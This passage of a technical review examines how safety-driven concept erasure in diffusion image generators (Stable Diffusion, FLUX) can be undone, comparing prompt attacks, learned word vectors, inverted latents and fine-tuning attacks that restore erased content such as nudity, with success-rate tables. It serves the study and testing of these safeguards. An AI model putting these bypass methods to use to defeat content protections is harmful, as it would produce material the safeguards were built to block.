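$P(x)$ is the unconditional likelihood, the chance that the model produces the image from an empty prompt. $P(c \mid x)$ is the chance that the concept describes the image, and it corresponds to the bracketed term in the guidance formula. Avoidance interferes with $P(c \mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$ for images that show the concept.

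Suppose the original model draws a church in 900 of 1,000 images when the prompt asks for one, and in 10 of 1,000 when the prompt is empty. Both kinds of erasure, avoidance and destruction, bring the first count close to zero. Destruction also lowers the second count, while avoidance leaves it roughly unchanged.

A method's stated goal doesn't show whether it destroys a concept. The probability formula that Gandikota and colleagues give for ESD seems to describe destruction, but ESD's training target applies only to prompts that name the concept. It doesn't require the model's predictions for an empty prompt to change. Those predictions may still change, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

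Erasure that depends on the prompt can fail in image editing. In an example from *ACE* (2025), a user uploads a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu and asks the model to add sunglasses. The instruction doesn't mention Pikachu, so it doesn't trigger the erasure, and the model edits the picture as usual. *ACE* therefore proposes also training the erasure into the unconditional prediction, which contributes to every image.

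### What the two accounts predict

| Observation | If the method avoids the concept | If the method destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| New word vectors, partly finished pictures or extra noise | Often bring the concept back | Do little more than they would in a model that never learned it |
| Images from the concept's name as erasure gets stronger | Change abruptly, then vary widely | Degrade gradually, then settle on something similar to the concept |
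| Neighbouring concepts | Mostly survive | Suffer more damage |

The replacement images vary under avoidance because the concept's name now works much like an empty prompt. Under destruction, the name still steers the model toward a specific result, but that result has changed. Lu and colleagues found the gradual pattern in Gradient Ascent, which trains a model to do worse on pictures of the concept, and in Task Vector, which shifts the weights in a direction meant to make the model forget. ESD showed the abrupt pattern. Lu and colleagues concluded that most current methods rely on avoidance, based on these patterns and on probes that recovered concepts without adversarial wording.

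Some methods don't fit clearly on one side of this division. Task Vector's replacement images suggest that it destroys the concept, but a model erased with it can still complete a partly masked picture of that concept. Results for MACE and STEREO also vary with the probe used. The study covered ten objects and three art styles, so its conclusion may not hold for nudity, violence or other concepts without a fixed appearance.

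The probes also give only indirect evidence about $P(x)$. A direct test would generate images from an empty prompt with the original and protected models and count how many show the concept. This is practical for the invented church, which appears in 10 of every 1,000 unprompted images. If a particular celebrity appears in only one in a million of the original model's unprompted images, even several million images would give only a rough comparison.

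Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise during generation can recover an erased concept. They assume that the protected model keeps weak traces of the concept in some half-finished images, and that generation without added noise never reaches those images. With random noise at every step, generation may reach one, and the trace may then develop into a full picture. They conclude that the probability of drawing the concept is greater than zero.

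That conclusion is very weak, because random noise gives every kind of image some chance of appearing, however small, even in a model that never learned the concept. Only the assumed traces could make that chance large enough to matter, and the probe is supposed to test whether those traces exist.

### A linear model of fine-tuning after erasure

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ask why ordinary fine-tuning should bring an erased concept back. They replace the whole network with a single matrix, which makes every stage easy to calculate:

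1. A picture is a list of numbers $x_0$. Training mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \sqrt{1-\nu}\,x_0 + \sqrt{\nu}\,\epsilon$, where $\nu$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1.
2. The model predicts the noise as $W x_t$, and training adjusts the matrix $W$ to reduce the average of $\|W x_t - \epsilon\|^2$.
3. The concept is a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ in the space of pictures. The projection $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and deletes the rest. Erasure has succeeded when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, meaning that the model predicts no noise in the concept's directions.
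4. A user then fine-tunes $W$ on new pictures. The gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, span a set of directions $\mathcal{S}$.

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that the concept starts to return whenever $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are not at right angles. Their first bound says that the part of the gradient in the concept's directions has at least this size:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L\| \ge 2\sqrt{\nu}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

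Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two sets of directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, so the theory implies that the suppressed concept will inevitably return to some extent.

The second bound concerns the size of the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\| \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\nu}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\nu)\lambda + \nu}$$

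where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in any of the concept's directions. When the pictures hardly vary in those directions, the denominator is small and a weak gradient can produce a large change.

### A case with two numbers

Take pictures made of only two numbers, which vary independently around zero. The second number measures the concept, so a picture without the concept has a zero there. Only one entry of the matrix then matters for the concept: the weight $w$ that the model uses to predict the noise in the second number. If that number has variance $\sigma^2$ in the training pictures, the best weight is

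$$w = \frac{\sqrt{\nu}}{(1-\nu)\sigma^2 + \nu}$$

Once the model has predicted the noise, it can subtract it to estimate the clean second number, which comes to $x_t(1-\sqrt{\nu}\,w)/\sqrt{1-\nu}$. With $\nu = 0.36$ and a variance of 1 in the original training pictures, the results are:

| Model | $w$ | Estimate of the clean number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | $0.8\,x_t$ |
| Erased | 0 | $1.25\,x_t$ |
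| Fine-tuned on pictures with the original variance | 0.60 | $0.8\,x_t$ |
| Fine-tuned on pictures without the concept | 1.67 | 0 |

In the third row, fine-tuning has restored the original weight, so the concept has returned completely. This can happen even if the fine-tuning pictures don't show the erased concept, as long as they vary along the same direction. Pictures of other celebrities might do this when the erased concept is one particular celebrity.

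The last row doesn't fit the theory neatly. Fine-tuning on pictures without the concept moves the weight even further, from 0 to 1.67, but the finished model produces no trace of the concept. With small training steps the weight passes through 0.60, so the original behaviour returns for a while and then disappears. The bounds cover movement of the weights in the concept's directions, not the concept's reappearance in pictures. The second bound is largest when the fine-tuning pictures vary least along the concept, but in this example the concept is then absent from the finished model's pictures.

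The erased model has a weight of zero, so it removes none of the noise in the second number, and that noise stays in the picture. A model that had learned to leave the concept out would have a weight of 1.67 and remove everything in the second number as noise. The condition $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ therefore describes a model damaged in the concept's directions, and almost any further training would repair the damage.

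In the example, overlap affects only where the weight ends up, not whether it starts moving. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-2\sqrt{\nu}$, or $-1.2$, whatever pictures the user chooses, because training adds noise in every direction.

Both bounds also need correcting. Suriyakumar and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$, which is zero unless the concept fills the whole space, so the first bound normally shows only that the gradient's size is at least zero. Restricting the calculation to directions within $\mathcal{S}$ makes $\gamma$ the squared cosine of the angle between two lines. At 60 degrees, the first bound is then 0.6, which is correct but only half the actual value of 1.2.

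The second bound is twice as large as the proof in the paper's appendix supports. With full overlap and a variance of 1, the bound requires the weight to move by at least 1.2, but the best move is 0.6. The proof also covers only a single training step of ideal length, while real fine-tuning takes many small steps and can stop after any of them.

A narrower result still holds. If erasure has set the model's predictions to zero in certain directions, further training will push the weights back into those directions.

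### How far the linear result reaches

The linear model has no prompt and therefore no guidance, so it can't represent avoidance, which is how most erasure methods work according to Lu and colleagues. It covers only erasure that changes the unconditional prediction, and real methods seldom aim to change that.

The analysis also treats a concept as a fixed set of directions in the space of pictures. That may be a fair approximation for a simple change of colour, but a church can appear at any size, in any position and from any angle, and any set of directions that captures all of those pictures also captures many others. A real network has many layers, so the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others, and the formulas for the gradient and the best weight no longer apply. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to such networks. LoRA fine-tuning is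 a further complication because it restricts how the weights can change.

Neither theory easily explains the differences between erasure methods. After Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on pictures of other celebrities, a classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 95% of images from ESD and only 0.4% from UCE. Under the linear theory, every successful erasure satisfies the same condition, so the theory doesn't distinguish between methods. The avoidance account doesn't separate these two either, because both look like avoidance in the probes. UCE held up under this fine-tuning but is easy to defeat with a new word vector, so a method's weakness against adversarial inputs is a poor guide to how well it will withstand ordinary fine-tuning.

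Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because it relinks the concept's name directly and edits only the cross-attention layers. Training on other people's names may do little to restore the old link. This is a conjecture, but it fits the avoidance account better than the linear one, because the model can still draw the face and the fine-tuning pictures never reconnect it to the name.

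### Predictions that an experiment could refute

The prediction about direction is the easiest to check in a real network. Let $\theta_o$, $\theta_p$ and $\theta_f$ be the weights of the original model, the protected model and the protected model after harmless fine-tuning. If fine-tuning reverses the erasure, its changes should point partly back towards the original weights, and this cosine should be positive:

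$$\cos\phi = \frac{(\theta_f-\theta_p)\cdot(\theta_o-\theta_p)}{\|\theta_f-\theta_p\|\,\|\theta_o-\theta_p\|}$$

Two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude, so even a small positive cosine would stand out. If the concept had clearly returned but the cosine was near zero, that would count against the theory, because the concept would have come back some other way.

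To test the claim about overlap, a tester could compare sets of harmless pictures on one protected model. Before any fine-tuning, the tester would measure how closely the gradient from each set lines up with the reversal of the erasure. The tester would then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set, with the same number of pictures and steps. If the sets with the least overlap restored the concept as often as those with the most, overlap would not be the explanation. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) might provide a suitable model, because its projection method for Stable Diffusion and FLUX looks closer to the erasure step in the linear theory than ESD does.

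The theory's prediction about noise levels is much harder to refute. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect the strongest gradients early in generation, when the picture is mostly noise, but expect the weights to be more sensitive in the middle and later steps. The theory could therefore explain the concept returning after fine-tuning only at high noise levels, because of the gradients, or only at low noise levels, because of the sensitivity. The prediction would be testable only if the theory specified in advance which effect is larger for a given model and set of pictures.

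## Experiments with adversarial inputs

An attacker can sometimes bring back a suppressed concept without changing the model's weights, by finding an input that the safety measure doesn't cover. Testers search prompts, word vectors, starting latents and partial images for the model to complete. Anyone can write a prompt, but the other inputs need an interface that accepts more than text. The more of the concept an input already contains, the weaker the evidence that the model itself has retained it.

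### Prompts

Three attacks from 2023 became standard tests that later work builds on. Ring-A-Bell compares the encodings of prompts with and without a concept to find what the concept adds, then searches for other wording that has the same effect. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) searches for a prompt that makes the protected model predict the same noise that the original model predicts for the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk adds noise to a picture of the concept and searches for the prompt that best helps the protected model predict that noise.

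Ring-A-Bell creates its prompts without using the protected model, so an attacker with only black-box access can use it. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the model's weights because they calculate how each change of wording would alter its predictions. If any of the three attacks succeeds, it proves that some text still leads to the concept, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that no such text exists, since a better search might have found a prompt that works.

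Mansi, Kori and colleagues distinguish between static and adaptive attacks in their threat model, a description of what an attacker knows and can do. The static attacker knows nothing about the protected model. The adaptive attacker knows its architecture, weights and erasure procedure, perhaps because the developer published them or an insider leaked them. Both attackers change only the model's inputs, not its weights.

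The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used an automatic detector to evaluate the results. Their method, TRuST, retrains only the cross-attention weights that most affect the concept, and reselects them at every training step. MMA-Diffusion, another static attack, prepares its inputs on a stand-in model.

| Model | Ring-A-Bell (static) | MMA-Diffusion (static) | P4D (adaptive) | UnlearnDiffAtk (adaptive) |
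|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 79.7% |
| ESD | 52.8% | 87.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| UCE | 33.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.0% |
| MACE | 7.6% | 37.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| TRuST | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

MMA-Diffusion, which uses prompts prepared in advance, has the highest score against all four protected models, even though adaptive attacks should be the harder test. An attacker with the weights can also send prepared prompts, so the best adaptive attack can't do worse than the best static one. The low adaptive scores for TRuST therefore partly reflect searches that failed to find prompts already known to work. The attacks start from different prompts, however, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. TRuST's score also varies between tests. In a separate test of numerical precision by Mansi and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the full-precision model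 4.9% of the time, about four times the rate in the main comparison.

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are also adaptive only in a limited sense. They optimise each prompt against the model under test, but other researchers designed them years before TRuST, and neither uses knowledge of the erasure procedure, which the attacker is allowed to have under the threat model. An attack designed around TRuST would be a harder test.

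### Learned word vectors

A prompt can use only vectors that belong to existing words, but an attacker who can feed vectors directly into the model can learn a new one from pictures of the target concept, as Pham and colleagues did with Concept Inversion.

*M-ErasureBench* compares prompts, learned word vectors and starting latents on its ten categories. It tests ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small add-on modules against adversarial prompts. Each score is the share of about 1,500 images in which an object detector finds the erased category.

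| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, learned from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Word vector learned on the protected model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent computed with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
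| Latent computed with the protected model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

In the white-box condition, the attacker learns the vector on the protected model itself, and ESD and UCE lose almost all of their effect. Receler does better on average, but its results vary widely between concepts. The rate for dogs rose from 2.0% with ordinary prompts to 92.0%, while the rate for birds rose from 2.7% to 18.0%.

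In the black-box condition, the attacker lacks the protected model's weights, so they learn the vector on the original model and transfer it. These vectors work less well, perhaps because they end up close to the concept's own name, which the erasure covers. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures made the vectors more effective, which *M-ErasureBench* attributes to a drift in their meaning. The attacker still has to insert the vector into the protected model, which a hosted service with only a text box doesn't allow.

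If a learned word vector gets a model to draw a concept, that is fairly good evidence that the denoising network can still draw it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers, far too few to hold a detailed picture, so most of the detail has to come from the model. Pham and colleagues' experiment with a missing handwritten digit supports this. *M-ErasureBench* doesn't include a comparison model that was never taught the concept, and it doesn't test the learned vectors on the original model.

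### Starting latents

Image-editing programs often need a starting latent from which the generator will reproduce a given picture. They can find one with DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards, starting from the picture and adding back the noise that the model predicts at each step. Attackers can do the same with a picture of an erased concept. They need control over the starting latent, which hosted services rarely give directly, although an editing service may itself invert pictures that users upload.

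All three methods in *M-ErasureBench* scored between 92.9% and 94.9% when given an empty prompt and latents computed on the protected model. These scores are weaker evidence of failed erasure than the word-vector results. The reference pictures came from the original model, which had drawn the right category 96.1% of the time, so nearly every picture survived conversion to a latent and back. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture itself, so it can encode the whole picture. As with null-text inversion, a model that never learned the category might also score highly.

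UCE scored about the same whether the latent came from the original model or the protected one. This suggests that UCE hardly changed what the model does with an empty prompt, as the avoidance account would predict. ESD scored 57.3% with latents from the original model and 92.9% with its own, so its training probably did change the empty-prompt predictions. But if so, latents computed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a closely related model, should fit ESD even less well than the original model's, yet they raised its score to 89.9%. *M-ErasureBench* suggests that these latents fall outside the region where training had suppressed the concept.

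The prompt used with the latent also affects the score. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are identical, so guidance has no effect on the round trip. Any other prompt moves the result away from the original picture, whether or not the erasure works. For UCE's own latents, the prompt "object" cut the score to 47.9%, but the name of the erased category cut it only to 91.2%. The erased name seems to have become almost equivalent to an empty prompt, which again fits avoidance.

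*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) also used inversion and found many different latents that made an erased model produce high-quality pictures of the concept. Their likelihoods overlapped with those of latents for unrelated pictures, so a check for improbable noise wouldn't catch them. Rusanovsky suggests that complete erasure may be intractable. However, a user may still be unlikely to hit on such a latent by chance, because the likelihood of this kind of random noise depends on the overall size of the numbers, not their arrangement, and only a tiny fraction of the arrangements may lead to the concept.

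*M-ErasureBench* also proposes a defence, IRECE, which finds the part of a half-finished picture that corresponds to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest latent test, IRECE lowered the scores to 35.1% for ESD, 54.5% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The defence works during generation, so someone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Pictures as context

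In their test with masked pictures, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also gave the classifier the unmasked part. They avoided this problem in a second probe by running the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the protected model. This probe requires the weights of both models, or at least a way to pass a partially denoised latent from one to the other.

When the original model ran the first ten steps, UCE completed the erased concept in 62.1% of images, compared with 78.0% when the original model ran every step. UCE's result is partly due to the original model, which had already set the rough layout. But the layout alone can't explain it, because Gradient Ascent completed the concept in only 3.2% of images after the same kind of start. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain Gradient Ascent's low figure, since the classifier still recognised unrelated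 concepts in 52.2% of its images.

The ranking of the seven methods depends on the probe. In the table, "new vector" means a learned word vector, "noise" means extra noise during generation, and "completion" means finishing a picture after the original model has run the first ten steps. The scores are averages over erased objects and art styles.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | New vector | Noise | Completion |
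|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% |

RECE most clearly shows that a method can pass one test and fail another. It extends UCE by repeatedly finding vectors that bring the concept back and editing those away. If UnlearnDiffAtk were the only test, RECE would look almost as robust as Gradient Ascent, but a learned word vector recovers the concept in more than half of the images. STEREO resists attacks that use prompts, word vectors and noise, yet it completes the concept in about a fifth of the half-finished pictures. This rate was 3.2% when the original model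 had run only five steps, so STEREO can still finish a concept once enough of the layout is there.

The noise results matter in practice because many image generators use a sampler (the procedure that carries out the denoising steps) that adds random noise at each step. With DDPM, a common sampler of this kind, the classifier found the erased concept in 13.0% of images from ESD-u, 20.4% from ESD-x and 16.9% from UCE. If each of these figures comes from one try per prompt, someone who changes this common setting would see the concept several times as often as in the "ordinary prompt" column.

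The conference version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier estimates how strongly a half-finished latent shows the concept and steers generation to raise that estimate. Lu and colleagues report that this recovered traces of the concept even from models that had withstood other probes. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could supply some of what the model lacks. Running the probe on a model that never learned the concept would show how much the classifier contributes.

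### Training erasure against attacks

If adversarial inputs defeat an erasure, a developer can search for such inputs during training and erase those too. This is adversarial training, and it alternates between two steps. The program first holds the weights still and searches for the input $c'$ that makes the current model behave most like the original model asked for the concept:

$$c' = \arg\min_{c}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon^*_{\text{concept}}\|^2$$

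The program then adjusts the weights so that the model's prediction for $c'$ moves towards the erasure target. Each adjustment changes which adversarial inputs work, so it has to search again.

AdvUnlearn applies this to an erasure objective like ESD's, replacing the concept's name with the adversarial input. STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes the model against the ones it found. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that the weakness lies in the target as well as the input. When they used ESD to erase nudity, the model's predictions changed for the word itself and a close synonym, but changed little for three looser synonyms. An attack can use whatever those looser synonyms still evoke.

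AEGIS therefore learns a vector near the middle of the whole group of related words, and builds the target from the original model's prediction for that vector:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^*_{\text{centre}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{blank}})$$

Replacing ESD's own target with this one reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.1% to 26.1%. Adding it to AdvUnlearn reduced the rate from 64.8% to 5.6%, so the choice of target accounts for much of the gain.

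To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move. Let $d = \theta - \theta^*$ be the displacement from the original weights, and $g_e$ the gradient of the erasure objective. If the next step would take the weights further away, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{g_e \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

With $\omega = 1$, the step is perpendicular to $d$, so a small step barely changes the weights' distance from the original. With $\omega = 0$, the step depends only on erasure. Training starts with a small $\omega$ and adjusts it as it proceeds, and it requires no images of the concepts to be preserved.

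Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, look instead at which adversarial inputs the training uses. They wrote 200 prompts related to nudity and measured how far each method's adversarial inputs lay from the centre of that group. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded less often against models trained on inputs closer to the centre. Its success rate was 12.7% against their method, S-GRACE, which used 32 inputs at an average distance of 22.8, and 21.1% against AdvUnlearn, which used 1,000 at a distance of 108.3. The relationship holds across five methods for nudity, but the methods differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that distance is the cause.

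### How large the gains are

Both studies tested erasure of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they disagree about which earlier method is stronger:

| Method | P4D, Li and colleagues | P4D, Yin and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 87.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 80.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 19.7% | 64.8% | 21.1% |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 29.6% | 14.1% | 31.0% |
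| AEGIS | 12.1% | not tested | 8.5% | not tested |
| S-GRACE | not tested | 14.8% | not tested | 12.7% |

AdvUnlearn barely improves on ESD in one study and cuts the attacks' success by around three quarters in the other. Mansi and colleagues also measured a 21.1% attack success rate for AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, though on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first two studies likely differ because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net, while AdvUnlearn can also train the text encoder. In an open-weight model, users can remove protection in the text encoder by swapping in the unprotected version, which remains public. S-GRACE has the same limitation, since it changes only the text encoder.

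In each comparison, the researchers' own method outperformed the earlier adversarially trained ones, and no independent group has yet reported matching figures for AEGIS and S-GRACE. Some of the margins are small. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages fit a test of 142 prompts, which would mean 12 successful attacks against AEGIS and 16 against SalUn, the safety fine-tuning method. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 142 is about 5% to 14%, so chance could easily produce that difference.

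However, SalUn's robustness comes with a much larger loss of image quality. Its FID, where lower is better, was 33.6, compared with 16.7 for the original model, 17.4 for AEGIS, 18.3 for STEREO and 19.3 for AdvUnlearn. Images also matched their prompts less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 0.311 for the original model to 0.303 for AEGIS, 0.290 for AdvUnlearn and 0.286 for STEREO.

FID may understate how much erasing one concept damages others. STEREO's FID is almost the same as ESD's 18.2, but when Lu and colleagues prompted for unrelated objects and styles by name, a classifier recognised them in 52.8% of STEREO's images and 70.4% of ESD-u's. The two studies erased different concepts, so the results don't contradict each other. But FID compares whole collections of images and can miss the loss of particular neighbouring concepts, the damage that broad erasure is most likely to do.

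### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training is most convincing when it stops attacks unlike those used in training. P4D is a poor test of this for AEGIS because its search has essentially the same objective as the search used in AEGIS's training. Ring-A-Bell is less similar and succeeded against AEGIS only 3.5% of the time, but it is a static attack. All three attacks in that comparison (P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk) work through prompts, so it doesn't test other kinds of attack.

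Receler has been tested against a wider range of attacks. *M-ErasureBench* found that Ring-A-Bell prompts did no better against it than ordinary ones, and takes this as proof that adversarial training works against such attacks. When Yin and colleagues tested Receler on nudity, Ring-A-Bell succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but P4D succeeded 31.2% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 42.3%. Against CPE, another adversarially trained method, Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 0% and UnlearnDiffAtk's was 30.3%. A good score against prompts prepared in advance is therefore weak evidence that a method will resist prompts optimised against the model.

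The protection weakens further when the attack doesn't rely on prompt text. With a word vector learned on the protected model, the categories Receler had erased reappeared in 56.0% of images, compared with about 90% for ESD and UCE. STEREO kept most of its advantage against learned vectors but lost part of it when the model completed pictures. Some of the gain therefore carries over to unfamiliar inputs, but how much depends on the method and the input.

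The results are worse for concepts without a fixed appearance. Yin and colleagues also erased violence and illegal activity, which they describe as broader and more complex than nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against S-GRACE 37.6% of the time for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity. Ordinary prompts for illegal activity succeeded only 12.2% of the time, so the erasure would have looked fairly effective in a test without an attack. S-GRACE was the strongest of the three methods tested on illegal activity, but it lowered the attack's success rate by only about a quarter, from 96.9% on the original model.

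## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights of a protected model can train the model further until ordinary prompts produce the suppressed concept again, without needing unusual inputs. In an adversarial fine-tuning experiment, the tester trains the model to restore the concept, then generates images from plain prompts and measures how often it appears. Repeating the measurement during training shows how the success rate changes with the amount of training.

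Bringing back an erased concept through fine-tuning does not always show that the concept survived erasure. Training on pictures of the concept may teach it to the model again. If the training signal comes from the original model, the attack may copy the ability from that model. Recovery using a signal from the protected model itself would be stronger evidence of survival.

### Two simple attacks on ESD and UCE

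Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant*, used fine-tuning to test whether erasure removes a model's ability to draw a concept or only suppresses it for certain prompts. They erased ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then attacked the protected models in two ways. DreamBooth, a common personalisation method, ties a few pictures of the concept to a rarely used word. ESD-Attack reverses ESD's training objective to strengthen the concept. Liu and Zhang kept both attacks simple because they wanted a diagnostic tool, not the highest possible score.

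An image classifier judged the ten objects, with these average results:

| Erasure method | Original model | Protected, no attack | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD-Attack recovered all of the accuracy that ESD had removed and 59% of what UCE had removed. The paper's text gives 59.03% as the average accuracy after ESD-Attack on UCE, but the rows of its table average 48.80%. The share of lost accuracy recovered is exactly 59.03%, so that figure was probably mislabeled as the average accuracy.

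The most effective attack depends on the erasure method and the object. Against UCE, ESD-Attack restored the tench, a freshwater fish, in only 4.5% of images, while DreamBooth restored it in 29.5%. For chain saws, the figures were 43.0% and 98.5%. A tester who ran only ESD-Attack would have greatly overestimated UCE's durability.

The chain saw's 98.5% is also well above the original model's 77.3%, which suggests that training on DreamBooth's pictures added something the original model lacked. Liu and Zhang didn't give the same training to the original model or to one that had never learned the objects. Their DreamBooth results therefore show that the concepts are easy to restore, but not how much of them was still in the weights.

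ESD-Attack needs no images, and Liu and Zhang describe it as using signals inside the erased model. That is hard to reconcile with ESD, since strengthening an erased model's response to the concept's name should push its images even further from the concept. Yet the attacked models came close to the original on most objects, with 89.8% against 89.3% for English springers and 77.8% against 78.8% for garbage trucks. This would make sense if the original model had supplied the training target, which the notation in their formula allows. In that case, the attack mainly shows that a protected model can relearn an erased concept from the original.

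Their formal criterion doesn't settle the question either. Under it, a concept counts as not genuinely removed if, after a small change to the weights and the prompt, the model has a nonzero probability of generating pictures of it. Even a model that never learned the concept could fail that test.

The style results are harder to interpret than the object results and are weaker evidence. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the CLIP similarity between the ESD model's Caravaggio images and a description of the style was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages only about 0.31 on ordinary prompts, so a score near 1 suggests a different scale or a mistake. Two of the averages reported for UCE also don't match the values in their rows.

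Liu and Zhang also timed the attacks on the cassette player, using one consumer GPU. DreamBooth took 245 seconds on average and ESD-Attack took 369. The cassette player is an odd choice because the original model rarely drew a recognisable one, but the training runs had a fixed length, so other objects should take about as long. Either attack takes far less computation than training a new model, the standard Creţu and colleagues set for open weights.

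### One attack on two kinds of generator

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, also attacked the flow-matching model FLUX.1-dev. Their attack, CSR, retrains the protected model to imitate an exaggerated version of the original model's response to prompts that name the erased concept. It needs no external image dataset and no knowledge of the erasure procedure.

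They compared CSR with four older attacks. ReFLUX also changes the weights, while UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell search for prompts. The protected models included ESD and MACE as well as four other methods:

- AC (Ablating Concepts) redirects the concept to something more general.
- EAP protects the neighbouring concepts that erasure damages most.
- EraseAnything, designed for FLUX, trains a LoRA to suppress the concept.
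- ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept.

The table gives the share of images that an automatic detector judged to show explicit nudity, from 285 images per protected model.

| Model and erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | ReFLUX | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, ESD | 0.70% | 3.51% | 5.26% | 11.23% | 8.77% | 35.79% |
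| SD 1.4, EraseAnything | 12.98% | 10.18% | 6.67% | 30.88% | 24.56% | 59.30% |
| SD 1.4, AC | 10.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.47% | 13.68% | 38.25% |
| SD 1.4, EAP | 1.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.75% | 3.16% | 33.33% |
| SD 1.4, ConceptPrune | 23.86% | 16.49% | 23.16% | 22.81% | 25.26% | 55.09% |
| SD 1.4, MACE | 1.75% | 6.67% | 0.00% | 2.11% | 2.11% | 20.00% |
| FLUX, ESD | 3.51% | 0.00% | 13.33% | 9.82% | 3.51% | 33.33% |
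| FLUX, EraseAnything | 10.18% | 23.86% | 23.16% | 18.60% | 17.19% | 52.63% |
| FLUX, AC | 18.60% | 23.86% | 17.19% | 39.30% | 21.75% | 53.33% |
| FLUX, EAP | 1.75% | 10.18% | 3.16% | 10.88% | 22.81% | 53.68% |
| FLUX, ConceptPrune | 9.47% | 24.21% | 16.84% | 29.12% | 1.05% | 51.58% |
| FLUX, MACE | 2.11% | 13.33% | 3.51% | 14.74% | 2.11% | 58.25% |

CSR had the highest score in all twelve rows. It raised the average from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX. The original Stable Diffusion model showed explicit nudity in 52.28% of images, so the attack regained about 73% of what erasure had removed. The same calculation gives 356% on FLUX, because the original model showed nudity in only 19.65% of images, far less often than the attacked models.

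The exaggeration probably accounts for most of that excess. Tae and colleagues also tried a version that copies the original model's response without exaggerating it. Against ESD, one run of this version reached 17.89% on Stable Diffusion and 10.88% on FLUX, compared with 32.98% and 38.25% for the full attack. Much of CSR's score on FLUX therefore measures how far training can amplify a concept rather than how much of it survived erasure. Giving the original model the same exaggerated training would separate the two effects.

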